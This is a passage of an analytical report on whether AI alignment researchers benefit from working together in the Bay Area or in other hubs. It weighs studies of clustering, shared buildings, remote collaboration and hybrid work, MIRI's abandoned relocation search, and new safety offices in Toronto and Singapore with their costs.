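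Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, studied top inventors who moved between American states because of income tax. A tax rise in New Jersey can push an inventor to California, but it shouldn't otherwise affect how many patents Californians file. Across 716 local labour markets between 1977 and 2009, each extra top inventor who moved in raised the patents of the area's other inventors by 6%. The rise was 4% among those who had never invented with the newcomer and worked for a different employer.

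Those percentages can't hold everywhere. The Santa Clara area received 724 top inventors in 33 years, or about 22 a year. If each one raised local output by 6%, a single year's arrivals would multiply it by 3.6, which is hard to believe. The average area received one about every two and a half years, so the estimate probably fits typical areas better than Silicon Valley. Murata and Nakajima count total patents by an area's other inventors, so part of the gain may come from more people inventing rather than each person inventing more.

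If something similar happens in alignment research, people outside an organisation get much of the benefit of the San Francisco salaries it pays.

### Academics who change university

Professors are probably a closer match for alignment researchers than patent-holders are, and moving seems to change their output very little. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) compares professors' work before and after a move. Their publications, citations and research novelty stayed close to the earlier trend. The clearest change was in their collaborators. But established professors bring projects and contacts with them, so this is weak evidence about how moving affects someone at the start of a career.

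Colleagues in the same field may still affect a researcher's output. Bosquet and colleagues (2022) found that economists published more when others in their field at the same university were productive, and that the gain was smaller for women and older researchers. *A Nonparametric Test for Cross-Unit Spillovers* (2026) reproduces their estimates. However, strong departments hire strong people, which would produce some of the same pattern even if colleagues had no effect on one another.

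The evidence therefore suggests that cities may help, and that younger people with many colleagues in their own field probably gain most, but it doesn't provide a reliable percentage. There is better evidence that face-to-face meetings spread ideas. *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters* reports that Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) used smartphone locations to identify meetings between employees of different Silicon Valley firms, and found that the firms cited each other's patents more afterwards. But people who arrange a meeting usually share some interest already, and they don't have to live in Silicon Valley to attend one.

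### Paris laboratories with new neighbours

The best evidence on shared buildings comes from the Jussieu university campus in Paris, which had to move its laboratories in five waves between 1997 and 2014 while contractors removed asbestos. Laboratories often had to leave at short notice and had little say over where they went. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used these moves to study what happened when two laboratories became neighbours without choosing each other.

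Sharing a building made a pair of researchers about 3.5 times more likely to publish together. Only 0.4% of pairs collaborated in a typical year, and moving into the same building raised that by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect took about two years to appear, which is much longer than a ten-week or five-month fellowship.

Almost all of the increase came from laboratories that had little in common beforehand, judging by the keywords in their papers and the work they cited. Laboratories in similar fields gained little, presumably because they already knew about one another from conferences and journals. When the moves separated two neighbours, their chance of collaborating didn't fall significantly. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, takes this as evidence that being close matters much more for starting a working relationship than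 for keeping one going.

Separation did have some drawbacks. Former neighbours gradually moved towards different topics. Neighbours were also 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the top quarter by citations, and pairs that moved apart became less likely to do so. The citation result is less certain than the rest because it is based on few joint papers.

Catalini's data also show that a simple comparison can exaggerate the effect of proximity. Before the asbestos work, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times more likely to collaborate than those in different buildings. During the moves, when they couldn't choose their neighbours, the difference shrank to 14% and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the original gap evidently came from people settling near those they already wanted to work with. Selection must also explain, to some extent, why people collaborate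 in a shared office in Berkeley that picks its members.

The main weakness of this evidence is that more joint papers don't necessarily mean more or better research. While a laboratory was displaced, it did a smaller share of its work with other laboratories on the campus, because it gained fewer papers with new neighbours than it lost with everyone else. Part of the effect of sharing a building may be to change who works with whom.

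### Start-ups on the same floor

*Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) examines much shorter distances, between 251 start-ups that rented rooms in a large American coworking building between 2014 and 2017. New tenants came off a waiting list and took whatever room was free, so neighbours were assigned almost at random. The researchers recorded when a start-up began to use a piece of web software, such as an error-tracking tool, that another start-up on the same floor already used.

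A start-up was 2.5 percentage points more likely to copy at least one tool from another start-up if the two were within 20 metres of each other. The increase was 3.7 points for pairs in different lines of business and about 1.4 points for pairs in similar ones. Beyond 20 metres, start-ups on the same floor were generally no more likely to copy from each other than those on different floors. The effect extended to about 30 metres, however, when the route between two start-ups passed through a shared kitchen or sitting area.

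Socialising seems to explain part of this. About 250 people came to the building's weekly lunch, and neighbours were more likely to attend the same lunches. Copying was most common between dissimilar neighbours that socialised, but dissimilar neighbours were somewhat less likely than similar ones to attend lunch together.

Mox occupies four floors and Constellation has occupied five. If their members behave like these start-ups, most members get little from most of the others except at meals and events. An office manager could test this cheaply by moving desks. But copying a web tool is a small decision, and Roche and colleagues studied only one building. They also found that start-ups were most likely to raise money if they attended the lunches and had a moderately varied set of neighbours. This evidence is weaker because founders who go to lunches may also be good at raising money.

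*Physical co-presence of workers is linked with the evolution of interfirm networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a larger scale. Firms in different industries were more likely to form new links when their workers' movements brought them into indirect contact. For firms in the same industry, the association was close to zero.

A dedicated AI safety office may therefore bring together the people who benefit least from sharing one. Two alignment researchers who read the same forum and go to the same workshops will probably hear of each other's work anyway. Someone who studies the inner workings of models may gain more from sitting near a security engineer or a policy researcher. On this evidence, Mox's mixture of safety groups and technology start-ups could be an advantage, although it came about partly for financial reasons.

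Short contact can also start a collaboration. Catalini describes an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2017), who randomly put scientists from one university in the same room for a 90-minute session to share information. Those who met were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. The price of an office desk could cover many such sessions for a remote researcher.

### Research teams spread across cities

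Many researchers already have collaborators elsewhere. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022; later version in *Nature*, 2023) compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents. The study called a paper disruptive if later work tended to cite it without citing the papers it built on, which suggests that it had replaced them.

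Among teams in one city, 28% of papers were disruptive, compared with 22% among teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Most of that gap disappeared when Lin and colleagues adjusted for field, period, team size and the individual authors, which left figures of 20.4% and 19.5%. The adjusted figures for patents were 58.2% and 56.5%. In relative terms, the unadjusted gap for papers is about a fifth, but the part that distance might explain is only about 3% to 4%.

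Distance had a larger effect on who helped conceive the research. Among papers that listed each author's contributions, when the same scientist switched from a local team to a remote one, the chance that they had helped conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the chance that they had performed experiments barely changed. Junior scientists saw the largest drop in conceiving research. In local teams, two authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, regardless of the gap in their fame. In remote teams, that chance fell from 33% for equally famous pairs to 23% for pairs with the largest gap.

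This might matter a good deal for beginners in alignment research, who need to learn how to choose a question. But teams don't form at random. A group that already has an idea may look for a distant specialist to run one analysis, and the data would then show a remote author who didn't help conceive the work. The teams were also often made up of professors at different universities, and most were unlike the remote teams at AI safety nonprofits, whose members work for one employer and talk every day. Many of the papers predate video calls.

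Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that citation inflation, the tendency for papers to cite more and more earlier work, distorts the measure of disruption. The average number of citations a paper received, the more usual measure, rose with the distance between team members. Quoting the headline result as proof that remote research is worse leaves out this rise in citations.

### Generating ideas by video

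Brucks and Levav (2022), in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation*, randomly assigned 301 pairs of people to work in the same room or by video call, so their result doesn't depend on who chose to work remotely. Each pair had five minutes to think of uses for an everyday object such as a frisbee. Pairs in the same room came up with an average of 7.9 ideas that judges rated as creative, compared with 6.7 for pairs on video. They repeated the experiment with nearly 1,500 engineers at a telecommunications company in five countries, who had to think of new products, and the pairs who met in person again produced more ideas.

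People on video looked more at their partner and less around the room, which Brucks and Levav think narrowed their attention. Video pairs were no worse at choosing which of their ideas to pursue.

The 18% advantage in creative ideas applies only to time spent brainstorming. If that is one week in ten, the gain over the whole year is under 2%, far short of the break-even gain, which is close to 18%. A remote team can also save its brainstorming for when it meets. Four trips a year at $2,000 each cost about 2% as much as employing a San Francisco researcher. A five-minute task involving a frisbee is also very different from the months a researcher may spend on a hard problem, where a lack of ideas may not be the obstacle.

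### Feedback for junior engineers

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) studied software engineers at a large American company with two buildings a few blocks apart. Some teams were all in one building and others were split between the two. Before covid, engineers who sat in the same building as their whole team received 22% more comments from colleagues in online code reviews than engineers on split teams. When the offices closed and everyone worked from home, most of the gap disappeared, which suggests that sitting together had caused it.

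Because of the extra comments, engineers who sat with their team wrote less code, especially the senior ones, who did much of the reviewing. Engineers with nearby teammates got smaller pay rises at first and larger ones later, as one would expect if they were learning. Women gave and received more of the extra comments.

Having even one teammate in the other building reduced feedback among those who still sat together, perhaps because the team moved its conversations online to include everyone. A nonprofit with eight people in Berkeley and one in Denver could therefore lose some of the benefit of its Berkeley office. Kairos is a similarly mixed team, as it is remote but has many staff in the Bay Area.

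The company didn't assign teams to buildings at random, and more comments aren't necessarily better comments. Still, the pattern is useful for deciding whom to bring into an office. Junior staff gain, but only if senior staff also come in and accept that they will get less of their own work done.

### Two days a week at home

*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a randomised trial of part-time remote work among 1,612 graduate employees, including software engineers, at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. For six months, those with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while everyone else came in five days a week.

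Resignations fell by a third, from 7.2% to 4.8%, most clearly among women, non-managers and people with long commutes. Bloom and colleagues found no difference in performance reviews or promotions over the next two years, or in the amount of code engineers wrote. Managers had expected hybrid work to reduce productivity by 2.6% on average, but by the end they thought it had increased productivity by 1%.

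If the same difference held all year, a nonprofit with 20 researchers would keep about one more each year. If replacing a researcher takes half a year's work, that is worth about 2.4% of the team's output, at almost no cost.

The trial shows that an organisation can benefit from an office without requiring people to be there every day. It did not test full-time remote work, because everyone still spent three days a week in the office. The employees already knew their jobs and one another, and the evidence on code reviews suggests that a new recruit might lose more by staying at home. Six months may also be too short for a team's shared knowledge to decline.

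### How the effects compare with the cost

The table shows the measured effects beside the gain each choice would need to produce. The figure for a shared building is relative to working from home, which would save $20,000 a year on a desk and meals.

| Choice | Measured effect | Gain needed | Who seems to gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco instead of Houston | 17% more patents in a cluster ten times as large, perhaps not causal | 19% to 38% | Younger people with many colleagues in their field |
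| A place in a shared building | 1.5 more collaborating pairs a year for every 100 pairs of neighbours | About 5% | People in different fields who haven't met |
| Five days in the office instead of three | None in reviews, promotions or code | Close to nothing in money, but more resignations | Probably beginners, if senior staff are there too |

Even if Moretti's correlation were entirely causal, the San Francisco cluster would have to be about 13 times the size of Houston's for a gain of 19%, and about 117 times the size for a gain of 38%. In alignment research it may well be more than 117 times as large. But the formula is based on ordinary differences between established clusters, so it is a poor guide when one city has as few people in the field as Houston does.

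The same formula suggests the choice between two established hubs matters much less. If London had half as many alignment researchers as the Bay Area, people there would each produce only about 5% less, which a small difference in salaries would outweigh.

In Lin and colleagues' unadjusted figures, local teams are 27% more likely than remote teams to produce a disruptive paper, which might justify paying a San Francisco salary. The adjusted difference is 5%, which wouldn't justify it unless the nonprofit would have paid nearly the same salary elsewhere. The adjusted figures are the better guide for an employer, because the employer is choosing where the same people should work.

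A shared building needs the smallest benefit to be worthwhile, but its effect on research output is the hardest to estimate from the evidence. One extra joint paper could be worth more than a year's rent, or it could replace a better paper that one of the researchers would have written alone. Since most of the benefit comes from meeting people for the first time, a researcher probably gains more from the first year in a shared office than from the fifth.

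### Patents, code reviews and start-ups as guides to alignment research

None of these studies measures work very similar to alignment research. Companies file patents to protect products and sometimes to use in lawsuits, and Wiebe suggests that this might explain why larger clusters produce more patents of lower quality. Alignment researchers mostly want others to use their results, so they publish them. Distance should therefore matter less to them than to inventors at rival firms.

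Some evidence indicates that how far knowledge spreads depends on what kind it is. According to *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (2025), research on European regions suggests that routine, unwritten know-how mostly stays local, while cutting-edge innovations spread widely. Alignment research involves both. Researchers can learn a new method from a paper, but it is easier to learn how to get an unstable training run to work, or to get a sense that a popular idea is a dead end, from someone at the next desk.

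Many alignment researchers also have their code reviewed as a normal part of their work. A reviewer can usually tell whether code runs, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was any good. The most valuable feedback a beginner can get may be a single remark that the project isn't worth doing, and counting comments would miss its value. The 22% figure understates the value of sitting together if such remarks are easier to make in person, and overstates it if a beginner can get them from a weekly video call with a good mentor.

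Start-ups in a coworking building can copy a neighbour's software in an afternoon and see whether it works. Most are also small and inexperienced, so they have reason to look for outside help. A new safety organisation is fairly similar in that respect, but an established one such as Redwood Research or METR is not.

Alignment research is also a smaller field. Moretti's clusters and the Paris campus contained thousands of people who had never heard of one another. Although alignment research has grown quickly, most specialists can still find one another through a few workshops and forums, so established researchers probably gain less from a hub. The findings about strangers are more likely to apply to newcomers, career changers and people from neighbouring fields, who don't have those contacts yet.

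The shared offices and remote programmes have published surveys, testimonials and lists of jobs, but nobody seems to have compared similar alignment researchers in different cities or followed their work after they moved.

A shared office could repeat part of the Paris study by assigning desks by lottery, which is easier than a lottery for admission because nobody loses a place. An office with 100 regular users, each with ten close neighbours, would have 500 neighbouring pairs. If these pairs collaborated at the same rates as the Paris laboratories, about two would collaborate in an ordinary year and nine or ten once proximity had taken effect, a large enough difference to notice. But the effect took about two years to appear in Paris, so the office would need members who stay that long, and many current users of these buildings are on fellowships that end within six months.

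## Proposals to leave the Bay Area or open more hubs

People have proposed leaving the Bay Area even though there is only weak evidence about how much a city helps researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came closest to leaving, and spent months in 2020 and 2021 looking for a new location. Most later proposals have been to open shared offices in more cities, which doesn't require anyone to leave Berkeley.

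### MIRI's search for a new home

MIRI has close ties to the rationalist community, a network of people who try to reason more accurately. Many of them worry about AI. One MIRI employee estimated that at least 400 rationalists lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. By autumn 2020 they were still paying Bay Area rents but could rarely meet. They also complained about wildfires, power cuts and crime, and some feared political violence.

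MIRI was then considering the Toronto area and rural New Hampshire. The employee argued against both because few people would follow. When the employee and some housemates went through the rationalists they knew, they could think of only five who might move to rural New Hampshire. The employee disliked living in the Bay Area but still recommended staying, with Boston as the fallback if California became unsuitable and Oxford if the whole United States did.

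By spring 2021, MIRI expected to move. Above all, it wanted a place where researchers could think unusually clearly, which it took to mean a quiet campus of at least 20 acres, close to nature but within driving distance of a city. It also wanted affordable housing, jobs for partners, stable taxes and politics, and an airport. After hundreds of hours of searching, it had found 30 promising areas, but only two of them had a suitable property.

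Bellingham, a town of 90,000 in Washington State, is about an hour and a half from Seattle, and its homes cost roughly 40% as much per square foot as Berkeley's. Peekskill, a town of 24,000 on the Hudson River, is a little over an hour by train from New York. MIRI also liked Austin, Reno and southern New Hampshire, but hadn't found a campus in any of them.

Many of the replies in *MIRI location optimization and related topics discussion* were about hiring. One person, who worked for Coefficient Giving but was speaking personally, worried that both towns were too far from major cities to attract good staff, especially people whose partners also needed jobs. Others who had lived outside New York said an hour's train ride to Grand Central often meant two hours or more door to door. Someone who expected to join the move had severe seasonal depression and estimated about a 40% chance of giving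 up on the Seattle area within a year or two.

In June 2021 MIRI decided to stay in the Bay Area. It had become less sure of its research strategy and didn't want to pay for a move based on a guess about what the organisation would look like in two or five years. Bellingham now seemed too isolated and too dark in winter, and Peekskill had a high rate of Lyme disease. MIRI planned to put less emphasis on working from Berkeley and expected some staff to live elsewhere, which gave individuals some of the benefits of moving without requiring everyone to agree on a town.

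### Why nobody wants to move first

Even an organisation that would prefer a cheaper city can end up worse off by moving there alone. Suppose ten organisations share an expensive city. Each gains $50,000 a year from every other organisation nearby, and would save $200,000 a year by moving somewhere cheaper. The table shows what one organisation gets from staying or moving, depending on how many of the other nine have already moved.

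| Others already in the cheaper city | Yearly benefit of staying | Yearly benefit of moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $450,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | $350,000 | $300,000 |
| 3 | $300,000 | $350,000 |
| 9 | $0 | $650,000 |

If all ten moved together, each would be $200,000 a year better off. But an organisation gains by moving only once at least three others have gone, so nobody starts. More generally, if there are n other organisations, k of them have moved, each neighbour is worth b and the saving is s, moving pays when:

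k > (n − s/b) / 2

One participant in the 2020 debate suggested an assurance contract, in which people promise to move only if enough others sign. The idea was modeled on the Free State Project, which persuaded 20,000 libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire. The participant thought 50 signatures might be enough for the rationalists. The contract helps with the fear of going first, but it doesn't force anyone to go, and by 2022 only about 6,000 libertarians had moved.

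A contract also can't help much if the most valuable neighbours won't sign. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI wasn't going to move to Boston and that Coefficient Giving probably wouldn't either. If four of the ten organisations in the example won't move and the other six move together, each of the six gets $200,000 in savings and $250,000 from its five neighbours, the same $450,000 it had before. The four that stay each lose $300,000 a year.

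The example assumes that a distant organisation has no value. If video calls and visits preserve half the value, moving becomes worthwhile once one other organisation has moved. Moving is also worthwhile when the destination already has enough other organisations, as it did when 80,000 Hours returned to Britain in 2019. A new hub in a small city has neither advantage at first, unless it can find people who already live there.

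### The case for more hubs

The LessWrong essay calling for more AI safety hubs suggests opening shared offices in cities with many technology workers but little AI safety work, such as Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal. An office could house new organisations, independent researchers, students and people working remotely for employers elsewhere, and could run events for anyone thinking of joining the field.

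The essay's main argument is about people who can't easily move, such as mid-career engineers and possible founders settled elsewhere. There is some evidence that such people exist. The founder of a shared office in Lisbon reported in *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* that many people became interested once it opened: "they just needed somewhere to go." The comments on MIRI's plan about partners' jobs also suggest that otherwise willing recruits may refuse to relocate.

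Nobody has measured how many people would change career if an office opened nearby. An office provides colleagues but usually not a salary, so an engineer in Denver would still need a grant, a local employer or one that hires remotely. The argument for opening an office is therefore stronger in a city where a few organisations are already willing to hire.

The essay also argues that too much concentration causes groupthink. This is plausible in Berkeley, where rationalists had about 30 shared houses in 2020, so disagreeing with a colleague could mean disagreeing with a housemate. A Boston resident saw a clearer status hierarchy in the Bay Area, where access to the best workspaces was a sign of elite status. They expected the same to happen in Boston once an office opened there.

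The essay cites as evidence that people in Britain and the Bay Area already have different priorities, and that debate between them improves the work on both sides. Their priorities may differ, but only the author's judgement supports the claim that debate improves the work. In the Paris study, laboratories that moved apart drifted towards different topics, which supports the idea that distance creates variety but doesn't show that the new topics were better. Offices in new cities may also remain quite similar to Berkeley if the same funder pays for them, their members read the same forum and many work for Berkeley organisations.

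The last main benefit is for remote workers, who would have company, seminars and a quieter place to work than home. A small office of mixed specialities could suit them, since the studies of proximity found the largest gains among people who didn't already know one another.

### Organisers, users and money

The essay gives four reasons for caution. The people who can set up a good office could be doing something else valuable. An office needs users, who may not come until it exists. Offices cost money, although according to the essay the field as a whole has enough. A new office may also draw people away from cities where they benefit from being together.

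In *Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?*, Topaz and Covarrubias (2025) asked people whether they would use a shared office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before deciding whether to lease it. This is much cheaper than renting a WeWork to find out who would come, as Lightcone did. But people can express interest without meaning to pay or turn up, so a deposit or a few trial weeks would have been a better test of demand.

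An office in a new city can easily lose the advantage of cheap rent if it is half empty. In August 2022, Coefficient Giving recommended $250,000 to rent and refurbish temporary space for a Harvard student group for one year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard AI Safety Office*. Excluding staff, that would have been about $8,300 per person with 30 users. With ten users, it would have been $25,000 per person, more than a private desk and meals in San Francisco.

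*AI Safety Hub Free Agency* proposes a way around the shortage of organisers. People who have already founded an organisation would spend three to six months in a new city, set up an office with a local leader who was responsible for the project from the start, and then advise that leader remotely. One founder might start three or four offices a year. The proposal cites Singapore and Lisbon, where newcomers to the country founded offices with local help.

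One reader was sceptical because a hub depends on local knowledge and contacts, and thought experienced organisers could give the same advice without moving. That would certainly be cheaper, but it might reach fewer people because it relies on a capable local organiser coming forward. The Lisbon founder's experience suggests that an outsider can sometimes get things started, but Lisbon and Singapore are successes picked for the proposal, which doesn't include the number of similar attempts that failed.

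### The US East Coast

In 2022, a forum post argued that the American centre of effective altruism should be between Boston and Washington rather than in the Bay Area. This part of the East Coast has more leading universities to recruit from and is closer to government and to biosecurity researchers. Travel is also easier, with a direct flight to London taking about eight hours from New York, compared with eleven from San Francisco.

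The post was about effective altruism as a whole, and its author accepted that the part working on AI should remain centred in the Bay Area. The argument is therefore much weaker for alignment research. The best part of the argument is about universities. One reader found that a ranking of the top 20 universities for AI research included five on the East Coast and only one, Stanford, in the Bay Area. But students can start a group at Harvard or MIT and move after graduating, so being near a university helps more with recruiting people than with keeping them.

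Other readers objected that Boston, New York and Washington aren't one place, because people can't travel between them for lunch every week as they can between Berkeley and San Francisco. The savings are also doubtful, since the post described New York as more expensive than the Bay Area. A nonprofit that mainly wants to cut costs would do better in Houston, or in Philadelphia, which another reader suggested for people who want children.

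The case for more hubs is strongest when each serves a separate speciality. Washington makes sense for policy staff, and Boston for researchers who need contact with Harvard and MIT. Neither hub would require the Bay Area's technical organisations to move.

### Criteria for choosing a city

A second 2022 forum post listed criteria for choosing hubs around the world. It gave most weight to local culture and the chance to work with people outside the movement, followed by quality of life, rules for setting up organisations and access to governments. Its other criteria included universities, visas, time zones, language and the risk of war. The Lisbon founder's list adds a strong local leader and existing groups that welcome help.

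These criteria often conflict. The 2022 post praised Toronto for its AI research and for Canada's immigration system, which is especially good for skilled workers. Toronto is three hours ahead of San Francisco and five behind London, so staff can meet colleagues in either city during the working day. But it has cold winters and a high cost of living.

Singapore's time zone is less convenient. In winter, 9 a.m. in Singapore is 5 p.m. the previous day in San Francisco, and 9 a.m. in London is 5 p.m. in Singapore. A researcher who works for a Berkeley nonprofit from Singapore will have to take calls early or late. But Singapore has good relations with both the United States and China, so it can bring together people who rarely meet in Berkeley.

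The Lisbon founder put more emphasis on places with no AI safety group, including Seoul, Kyiv and several small EU countries. South Korea makes many of the memory chips that AI needs, and every EU member has a vote on European rules. These are better reasons to base policy work there than technical research, since an alignment team in Estonia, for example, would still need experienced colleagues.

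### Toronto

Trajectory Labs, a nonprofit shared office in downtown Toronto, has been running since January 2025. In *Announcing Trajectory Labs*, Gibney and Eberschlag described more than 30 users with 24-hour access, two community lunches a week, and frequent talks, meetups and hackathons. Membership was free for those admitted, and Coefficient Giving funded the office.

The announcement gives no budget. Gibney and Eberschlag managed the office, one as executive director and the other as operations generalist. If the premises cost $250,000 a year, like the Harvard office, and the two managers earned $80,000 each, the total would be $410,000 a year, or about $13,700 for each of 30 users. That is well below San Francisco's $20,000 for a desk and meals, though Toronto provides far fewer meals.

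Most of the full-time AI safety workers were independent or working remotely for nonprofits. The announcement's examples include researchers at Epoch AI and FAR.AI, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, a policy specialist and people changing career. One was finishing the MATS extension while helping to organise a local AI safety meetup. Toronto had evidently solved the shortage of initial users, because remote employers and the university had already created a group of people who could share an office.

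The city also has some research funding. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $101,000 for a University of Toronto group that works on language models and AI safety, about half of it conditional on matching donations. But the office's announcement came too early to include results, such as how many members had changed career because of the office or how much more the remote researchers were getting done.

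### Singapore

The Singapore AI Safety Hub began as a shared office and events space. By March 2025 it had a programme manager, who spoke that month at an event described in *Chop Chop Talk Shop* by Lorong AI, a more general shared office for people working on AI in Singapore. The hub says its launch party drew 112 people, but most were presumably guests, so the figure is weak evidence of how many desks the hub fills.

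The five members who spoke at the party came from Truthful AI, FAR.AI, Apart Research, The Future Society and PlethorAI. As in Toronto, several worked for organisations based elsewhere. According to *FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*, FAR.AI has opened an office in the city, its first outside the United States, and calls it a long-term base for the region. This is promising for Singapore because an established employer can offer jobs that a shared office can't.

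The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $336,000 for the Singapore organisation, including $36,000 conditional on matching donations. If that covered a year, it would be less than a third of LISA's basic budget. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, so Singapore and Toronto, at least, had different main donors.

The Singapore AI Safety Hub has since expanded beyond providing desks and events, and now describes itself as working on research and field-building, according to Lorong AI. It helped organise a workshop on research priorities with support from a government agency. 38 people had registered on the event page, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the hub's *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*. The hub is also among the organisations interested in a planned AI park with room for up to 70 companies and 200 homes, due by 2028, according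 to W.Media's *Singapore to build Kampong AI, its first AI park*.

Singapore AI Safety Hub scheduled its first residential fellowship, *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*, for 21 September to 4 December 2026. The fellowship offered 5,000 Singapore dollars a month (about US$3,900), travel, housing and up to US$30,000 of compute for each project. The announced mentors came from institutions including Oxford, the National University of Singapore, and Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China. Bringing together people from such different institutions is a better answer to groupthink than opening another office for people who already work with Berkeley, although it will take time to tell whether it helps.

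| | Toronto | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Since January 2025 | By March 2025 |
| Known use | Over 30 people with office access | 112 people at the launch party |
| Known funding | Coefficient Giving | $336,000 recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 |
| People it serves | Remote workers, students and career changers | Remote workers, local practitioners and visiting fellows |
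| Main development since opening | Frequent local events | Plans for a residential fellowship, with some mentors from Chinese universities |

### New recruits or people who would have moved anyway

The number of people in an office doesn't show how much it has added to the field, because that depends on what they would have done without it. If a Toronto member would have stayed in an ordinary software job but took up useful safety research because of the office, the office deserves some credit for a new researcher. If the member already worked remotely for FAR.AI, the office adds only the benefit of having colleagues around. If the member would have moved to Berkeley, the loss to Berkeley offsets part of Toronto's gain.

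Spreading researchers across locations may still be worthwhile. Someone who moves from Berkeley to Toronto might accept a lower salary, be happier and stay in the field longer. But the people still in Berkeley lose a possible collaborator, and research on clusters gives no reliable estimate of how much that matters. The loss should be small if one person leaves a large hub, and larger if a new office attracts most of the senior people in a speciality.

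According to available descriptions, the Toronto office mainly serves people who already lived there, so it seems unlikely to have weakened Berkeley much. But many of its members also didn't need the office to enter the field, so its value to them depends on how much more productive it makes them. If a remote researcher costs $200,000 a year and a place in the office costs $13,700, the office has to raise their output by about 7% to pay for itself.

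The test is harder to pass for career changers. If the Singapore hub's $336,000 covered one year and recruiting were its only benefit, it would have to bring in about six new researchers to match even the highest estimate of AI Safety Camp's cost, $60,000 per new researcher. That comparison is too strict because the hub does other things too, but a launch party and a busy calendar don't show whether it has recruited close to six.

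New hubs may also be a route into the old ones. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* expects some local leaders to leave for London or San Francisco, and one of its measures of success is that at least five people from each new city get further fellowships or safety jobs. Many of those fellowships and jobs will be in the existing hubs. These moves would be good for the field if the people wouldn't have entered it otherwise, but each departure leaves the local office with fewer experienced members to teach newcomers.

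Offices could learn more by asking applicants where they would live and what they would work on if rejected, then tracking what happens to both those admitted and those rejected. The answers would be imperfect, because applicants have an incentive to say they need the place. For the Singapore fellowship, which requires relocation, the more useful questions are whether fellows had offers from Berkeley or London and whether they stay in Singapore afterwards.
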